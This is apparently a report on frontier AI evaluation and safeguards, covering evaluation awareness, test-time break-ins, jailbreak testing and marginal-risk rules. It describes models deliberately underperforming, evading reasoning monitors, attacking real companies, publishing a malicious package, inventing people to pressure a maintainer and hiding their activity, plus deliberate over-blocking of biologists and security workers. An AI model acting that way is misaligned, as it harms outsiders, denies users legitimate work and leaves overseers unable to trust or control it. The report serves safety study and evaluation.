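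For Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also suppressed that activity, which can show whether recognising a test changes what a model does. For later models, Anthropic used AI investigators with similar tools to look for audit transcripts in which recognising the test shaped a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), they found this in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse, or by how much.

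The objection is fair, because the damage to the evidence depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose Mythos 5.2 had passed 10,000 audits and a sceptic threw out 43% of them. The remaining 5,700 would still put an upper bound of about 5.3 in 10,000 on the rate of bad behaviour, instead of 3 in 10,000, which is a modest loss. But if the model recognised nearly every test for one danger, such as sabotage, thousands of clean audits on other subjects would not make up for the lost evidence.

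OpenAI's models show the problem more clearly. In 24% of runs of UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, and UK AISI left it out of some experiments because the institute could no longer be confident of what they showed. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but this improvement is hard to interpret because the signs of awareness also increased.

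Deliberate underperformance also weakens tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities. In the previous section's example, failing the test lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 10% to about 0.3%. If a dangerous model deliberately failed half the tests it could pass, the same result would lower the chance only to about 6.6%. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for this behaviour when testing it for dangerous abilities.

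Developers try to reduce these problems by making tests more realistic, studying internal activity and asking models afterwards what they thought was happening. All of these methods have limits. The messages an auditor invents often read as if an AI wrote them, which reveals the test. Asking a model about a test can also suggest the answer. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of UK AISI's runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked about it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model that excuses harm on those grounds will sometimes be mistaken about being in a simulation.

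### Break-ins during tests

Several models made this mistake in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests and on 30 July reported three similar incidents. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

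The case with the most serious implications for Anthropic's view of its models involved Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes, to get the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

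Claude Opus 4.7 did more direct damage. In four runs it attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, even though it recognised the company was real. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into another company's system but stopped when it realised the target was real. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so, and it went on to break into an outside system.

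UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different failure of containment. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to measure their full ability, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

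UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The runs weren't independent, though, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. The task was also impossible as described in some runs, but the model misbehaved in others where it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

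Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem was not limited to one developer's training or one contractor's mistake.

#### A revised explanation

Anthropic at first called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been wrong about their surroundings and arguably had good reason to be. It took some comfort from the fact that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

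Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on. The reassuring example was also weak, since the research model backed away in only about 5% of runs when Anthropic replayed it from the point where it had stopped.

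The best evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 could read the evidence from the PyPI incident correctly but did not do so while pursuing its goal. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence individually, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions.

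In its four incidents, Anthropic saw no sign of models working together, pursuing their own goals or hiding what they had done. UK AISI's case was worse in this respect because it involved deceiving people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that behaviour severe.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this serious. Earlier system cards described milder forms, such as a model rationalising price-fixing in a business simulation. No audit had used a hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic is also still adapting its audits to cover tasks with thousands of steps. The PyPI incident involved 1,881 actions, and models that behave well in a short conversation may behave differently after a day of failed attempts.

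### Replaying the attacks

UK AISI investigated what would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the submission and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator generating the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed.

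Despite the new information, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. Yet after about four edits, when researchers stopped to ask, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they gave that answer, but Opus 5.5 did not.

A model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently in the middle of a long task, which weakens any assessment that relies on asking the model what it would do. UK AISI suggests that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but it could not test this because it lacked details of the training.

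An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Anthropic found a similar pattern with Opus 4.7. Evidence that the target was a real business hardly changed how often the model acted against it (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The rules of the task seem to have influenced these models' behaviour more than the harm they might do.

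The rules also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder of which systems were within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The same effect may help explain why one of Anthropic's results looks different from UK AISI's. When Anthropic added a line to the model's latest result clearly stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to publish its package there, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. UK AISI had put its information in a summary of earlier work, where the model may have given it less weight.

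A replay begins after the model has started misbehaving, so it shows only how hard the model is to stop. To measure how often models start misbehaving, both organisations built new simulated exercises that began from a clean record or from a list of failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which each of four Claude models misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave a sandbox during coding work (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK AISI) |
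|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The two hacking exercises give very different rates for the same models. Anthropic counted several kinds of severe act, including faking an identity, while UK AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. The rates therefore depend heavily on how the test is designed, and neither column predicts how often a customer would see such behaviour. But both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the models around it. The sandbox results show recklessness outside hacking tasks and in another model too. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs.

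### Whether newer models are better

The newer Claude models clearly did better on these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training can reduce bias. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and for respecting limits. On a scale where 10 is the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. Both versions had the same starting point, so the extra exercises probably caused much of the difference. However, Anthropic measured the bias in simulated audits, and the experiment doesn't rule out that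 the extra training also made the model better at recognising such audits.

UK AISI found that the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so it declined to attribute their improvement to better alignment. Anthropic's results suggest that suspecting a test can also make models look worse. In its hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Their rates of 31% and 33% may therefore partly overstate what they would do to real targets. The evidence supports a real reduction in biased reasoning, but it can't show how large the reduction would be outside a test.

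When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, seemingly more because it lacked the means than because it showed restraint. Its successors did try, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-6 Astra often believed that the results were fabricated, which complicates the comparison, but the increase is what one would expect if more capable models faced fewer obstacles and nothing else held them back.

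A developer that sees a low rate of bad behaviour should therefore find out why it is low. The rate may stay low in the next generation if the model refrains because it recognises the harm. But if the model just can't find a way to behave badly, the rate is partly a measure of capability and will probably rise.

### How far the incidents should change a release decision

The incidents happened under unusual conditions. The developers and testers had told the models to break into something, removed safeguards that customers would face, and let the models run unsupervised for hours, sometimes on an impossible task. Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents alone are not a strong reason against releasing the model with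 those classifiers.

They matter much more if the developer plans to give vetted security firms a version with fewer safeguards. Those customers will ask the model to attack practice systems, let it run for a long time and sometimes make mistakes in setting up the network. These conditions are almost the same as those in the tests. The developer should assume that a misconfigured exercise may lead the model to attack someone outside it, and judge whether the customer's own controls would contain the attack.

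In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, during internal use as well as evaluations, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. But the danger grows with the access people give a model, as in the argument about the mountaineering guide, so a model that works around restrictions is a poor candidate for broad access.

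Monitoring can catch some of what audits miss. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and found that they reliably caught behaviour like that seen in the incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews sessions afterwards, would probably have missed the PyPI attack because the model's stated reasons led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Audits and monitors aren't independent protections if the same bad reasoning may mislead both. UK AISI and Anthropic both concluded that isolation has to work even when the model behaves badly.

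The incidents should also lower confidence in clean audits. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

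The benefit in that decision was clear because employees used both versions and preferred one. The audits found only a small difference in safety, which they could not distinguish from chance. A developer in that position knows only that its tests did not detect a difference, which is much weaker than knowing that the versions are equally safe. It could run more audits in harsher conditions until the uncertainty mattered less than the gain in usability, or release the more cautious version first and accept some complaints about laziness.

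## Testing whether safeguards are strong enough

When a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this as common practice among the industry body's members.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, it relied on safeguards alone to keep the public from using Mythos 5's full ability to exploit software flaws. In a test without safeguards, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable Claude model available to everyone.

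These safeguards protect the model only while it runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritizing this.

### The layers of protection

The innermost layer of safeguards is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on single harmful requests across 16 subjects with no other safeguard running, and it gave a harmless response 97.1% of the time, failing on about one request in 34.

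Fable 5 screens every conversation for hacking with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, itself a language model, and blocking depends on both results. In one set of hacking tests where nobody tried to evade these safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. An attacker could keep whatever the model had written by then.

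Anthropic's own apps notify the user when they reroute a flagged request to a weaker model, while the programming interface blocks the request unless the customer has set up a fallback. Rerouting limits an attacker to the help the weaker model would give anyway, and an honest user still gets an answer.

Other layers focus more on the user than on the individual request. Account checks let a developer offer more to verified professionals. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including from business customers, for 30 days so that staff can find attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Customers lose some privacy as a result, but Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it.

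None of these layers is mature. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (June 2025) still called the field "nascent" and documented limitations of the methods the Forum's members used.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier can miss a harmful request or interrupt a harmless one. Because almost all requests are harmless, even a very accurate classifier interrupts more harmless requests than harmful ones.

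Suppose a model has 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It misses ten harmful sessions and interrupts about 500,000 legitimate ones. Only about one in 500 flagged sessions is harmful, so the developer can't reasonably close an account because of a single flag.

Having a larger classifier recheck flagged sessions can prevent most unnecessary interruptions. If it clears 90% of the harmless sessions and keeps 99% of the harmful ones flagged, the number of interrupted sessions drops to about 50,000, while the number of missed harmful sessions rises from ten to about 20.

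The developer can also make the classifier stricter. As a hypothetical example, suppose a strict setting catches 99.9% of 1,000 harmful sessions but also flags 20% of 10 million harmless ones. It misses one harmful session and interrupts two million harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and both do more harm when the model is more capable. Interrupted users get a weaker model's answer and miss a larger improvement, while a successful attacker gets more dangerous help.

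| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an interrupted session | $1 | $5 |
| Expected damage from a missed harmful session | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Total cost, ordinary setting | $1 million | $52.5 million |
| Total cost, strict setting | $2.05 million | $15 million |

The ordinary setting is better for the old model and the strict setting is better for the new one, because the damage from a missed session has grown a hundredfold while the cost of an interruption has grown only fivefold. If both had grown fivefold, the ordinary setting would still be better. The switch is the correct choice for the developer, but it harms honest users, whose losses rise from $500,000 under the old arrangement to $10 million.

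The safety index that Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones, because a score based only on harmful requests would give full marks to a model that refuses everything. One of the index's five tests checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when faced with common adversarial techniques.

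### Fable 5's safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. The company calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The average interruption rate was under 5%, but biologists lost nearly all use of the model for their research. If 2% of sessions concern biological research, blocking all of them raises the average by only two percentage points. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block on the grounds that harmful and useful work can look very similar. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, from toxic components of snake venom.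 Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. People asking about laboratory results or symptoms benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic said the new classifier would "generally" still react to harmful content, but didn't report how many harmful requests it missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from a more precise classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

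Security workers faced a different problem. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers aim to block them all.
- High-risk uses include testing a client's network by breaking into it. Security firms do this every day, but a classifier can't see whether the client agreed. Fable 5 blocks these requests too.
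- Low-risk uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of them but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, should get through, and any block is probably a mistake.

Even an honest security firm therefore couldn't use Fable 5 for its most ordinary service. Better classifiers can't fully solve this, because a thief and a consultant may send the same request, word for word. The developer has to find out who is asking, which is why Anthropic planned to keep blocking such work until it had better access controls.

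Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's use for building advanced AI models, fearing that such work would speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It said the restriction would not affect the vast majority of AI research. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. Unlike the other safeguards, this one also keeps a product from competitors, so outsiders have more reason to ask whether the danger justifies it.

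### The evidence at launch

To test its safeguards against misuse for hacking, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks and invited people to get the protected model to complete them. It chose tasks that older Claude models could usually do, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not a lack of skill. A jailbreak that worked for one task counted as a minor success, but the main goal was to find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all of the tasks.

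| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five seeking a universal one | One Firefox attack and several simpler tasks, none universal |
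| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | 5% of short tasks completed |

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, most of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8, with the same classifier but a different probe. The number of hours is an estimate based on the number of attempts, and works out to an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

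UK AISI's result is more worrying. Its experts made progress attacking the final safeguards within hours. They had not reliably completed a long attack by release, but they were still working on it. The institute warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because its methods needed a lot of adaptation.

The automated attacker provides the best evidence of improvement because it attacked several models in the same way. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. This is a large gain over earlier models, but it doesn't show how well a skilled outsider would do, because Anthropic built both the attacker and the defence, and the tasks were short and mostly simple.

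### What hours without a success show

Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate. If 1,000 hours of testing produce none, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per 1,000 hours. That limit is not very reassuring for a model with millions of users, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use. If 200 people each spend ten hours a week trying to jailbreak the model, that is 2,000 hours a week, and at the upper limit they would find six universal jailbreaks a week.

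The rate isn't constant either, because skill varies. If only 5% of the hours came from people with any real chance of success, the test contains 50 useful hours, and the limit becomes one jailbreak per 17 hours of expert work. Experts also learn from failure, so a team's hundredth hour on the same safeguards is worth more than a hundred separate first hours. Attempts averaged 36 seconds, which suggests that much of the bounty was closer to separate first hours.

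If testers try for a long time to break the safeguards and fail, casual attackers will probably fail too. The result also gives a lower bound on the effort needed, provided that the testers were as skilled and motivated as the attackers the developer has in mind. It can't show that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic did not claim that it did. The company expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and wanted any remaining jailbreak to be so slow and laborious that staff could detect it before anyone used it on a large scale.

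On that view, the classifiers mainly give the developer time to respond. Suppose a criminal group needs five days to find a jailbreak. The safeguards have worked if the developer notices the attempts on the third day, but they have failed if the group finds the jailbreak unnoticed and uses it rarely. Bounty hours measure how long the classifiers resist attack, but the outcome also depends on how quickly staff notice an attack and respond. A developer could test this by hiring a team to attack the live service without warning the staff who monitor it.

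### Other developers' safeguards

OpenAI judged its own safeguards for GPT-6 Astra sufficient for release, and Anthropic did the same for Fable 5. Each company chooses its own test tasks, attackers and definition of success, so the results are hard to compare. Comparisons are fairer when outside testers attack several companies' models in the same way.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, tested the safeguards of four models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to make each model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for less than $300.

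The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is a more useful measure than the hours it takes, because a developer can compare the cost with what an attacker stands to gain. A cost of $300 would deter few people hoping to extort money from a company. FAR.AI's testers did not break the safeguards on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this shows only that breaking them would take more effort than the testers put in.

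The security firm Gray Swan, which also ran the bounty for Anthropic, publishes results for newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical weapon. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons was similar, at 6.2%.

If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a 51% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again, and a developer that monitors accounts may close the attacker's account long before the fiftieth attempt. Each success also provides only one of the many pieces of help needed to build a weapon. Still, against a persistent attacker, a fourfold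 difference in the success rate per attempt matters less than it first appears, and detecting repeated attempts matters more.

### Grading jailbreaks

Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards, and the response led to its temporary suspension. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same work, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached anything uniquely dangerous.

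Nobody had an agreed way to say how serious such a finding was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's early version scores a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Help that speeds up experts scores highest.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same method works.
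- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the method needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores are. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it.

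Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

The new scale includes other companies' models in the baseline for measuring added risk, whereas Anthropic's first safety policy excluded them. A jailbreak is therefore rated less serious as soon as a rival openly offers the same help. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking help that is available everywhere achieves little. It would be a poor way to judge whether the industry is getting safer, because every jailbreak could score zero while all the models were dangerous.

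Because the scores are added together, a secret jailbreak that gives experts great help could get a lower total than a well-known trick of little value. Reviewers can correct this by raising the level, but the rules don't require them to.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this approach to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for rating flaws in ordinary software. However, a programmer can often remove a software flaw without affecting anything else, while a developer usually fixes a jailbreak by training a classifier to block more. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon method stopped it in over 99% of cases, but also interrupted more harmless coding work. If developers respond to every minor jailbreak this way, each fix disrupts honest users a little more, so a scale could be as useful for identifying which jailbreaks to ignore as for identifying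 emergencies.

By November, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria.

Even with a shared scale, developers may end up scoring their own safeguards. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The reply may well be right, since rerouting makes it easy to mistake a weaker model's answer for Fable 5's. But Anthropic was judging the safeguards on a model it sells. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have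 an incentive to play down such findings. Gleave adds that confidentiality agreements can keep researchers from publishing what they find, and that even looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules. Researchers who fear losing their accounts may not report a jailbreak, and the developer may then mistake the lack of reports for evidence that its safeguards work.

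## Weighing a release against what rivals offer

A developer that knows some attackers will get past its safeguards may still argue that a release adds little danger, because those attackers could get the same help from another company's model. In the locksmith example, the firm's marginal risk was zero as long as a rival opened doors for anyone who asked. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2 in 2019, and several developers now allow for the argument in their safety frameworks.

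Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept that comparing a model with some baseline is usually sensible, because total risk is hard to estimate, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They suggest that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures on the grounds that another airline had killed more people.

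### When the argument holds

A release adds no danger only if the alternatives are just as usable for attackers, have no stronger safeguards, and would exist whatever the developer decides.

An attacker can use an alternative only if they know about it and are able to switch, which may mean finding suitable hardware and setting up an open-weight model. Suppose 100 people want help with a crime, and a model's help would let 50 of them succeed where they would otherwise fail. A rival offers the same help without safeguards, but only 70 of the 100 know about it and can get it running. If the developer blocks everyone, 70% of the 50 crimes, or 35, still happen. If it removes its safeguards, all 50 happen. The rival's model therefore reduces the marginal risk from 50 crimes to 15 but doesn't eliminate it. Even someone who already has the rival's model may gain from a new one by using each for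 what it does best.

Comparing safeguards is difficult because companies keep some of them secret. Outside tests such as FAR.AI's help, but weak safeguards matter only if the model is capable enough to cause harm. After Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic made a better comparison by checking whether other companies' models could do the same work.

The last condition is safest to rely on when a rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. If the rival keeps its weights private, it can fix its safeguards later, and a developer that has loosened its own in the meantime may then have the weakest in the industry.

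The argument that a release adds little risk when rivals already offer similar capabilities is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. If two chatbots give dangerous health advice, each harms its own users, whether or not the other exists. The same applies to loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%.

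Williams and colleagues also describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine, so each company's marginal contribution is zero, even though together they caused the illness. Similarly, every release in an industry could pass a marginal-risk test while the industry as a whole became very dangerous.

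### From open weights to safety frameworks

The marginal-risk argument became prominent in 2024, when researchers and governments debated whether to restrict open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging these models by the risk they add beyond existing technology, such as web search and closed models. They found too little research to determine this added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. In practice, the lack of research favoured release because those who wanted restrictions had to make the case for them, although it didn't show that the added risk was small.

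Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would be critical. Meta also called open release essential to American leadership in a fiercely competitive field in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*. Competitors therefore strengthened the case for release in two ways. Their models lowered the risk that Meta attributed to its own, and staying ahead of them was a benefit. Meta replaced this framework in April 2026 and relied on safeguards when it applied the new one to Muse Spark 1.1.

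By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Microsoft compared a model's help with that of available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared it with other public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, applies if another developer has a model with High or Critical ability but lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune reported criticism of a one-sentence version in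 which OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements". That version omits the conditions, which make the clause much narrower.

Whenever OpenAI's safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". This provision is less noticed but may matter more, because a rival's poorly protected model could make an ordinary release easier to approve, and OpenAI would have no specific duty to announce that the comparison had affected its decision.

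Google DeepMind also lets its staff consider whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. If so, they may conclude that a release is less likely to add much risk. The company doesn't promise to stay ahead of the rival or to announce that it used the comparison. It can also accept protecting a model's weights only as well as others protect those of similar models. However, it doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misalignment and automated research. This is sensible because the risks of losing control of different models add up.

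#### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. It also had to consult governments first. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

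The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was never entirely unconditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that the policy always warned of this, but concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with its existing protections and must add stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

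Anthropic must still acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must also use its risk report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, give the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

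If the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy doesn't define "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so the officer helps decide whether a decision they share with the chief executive needs the extra approval.

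The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model here means one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
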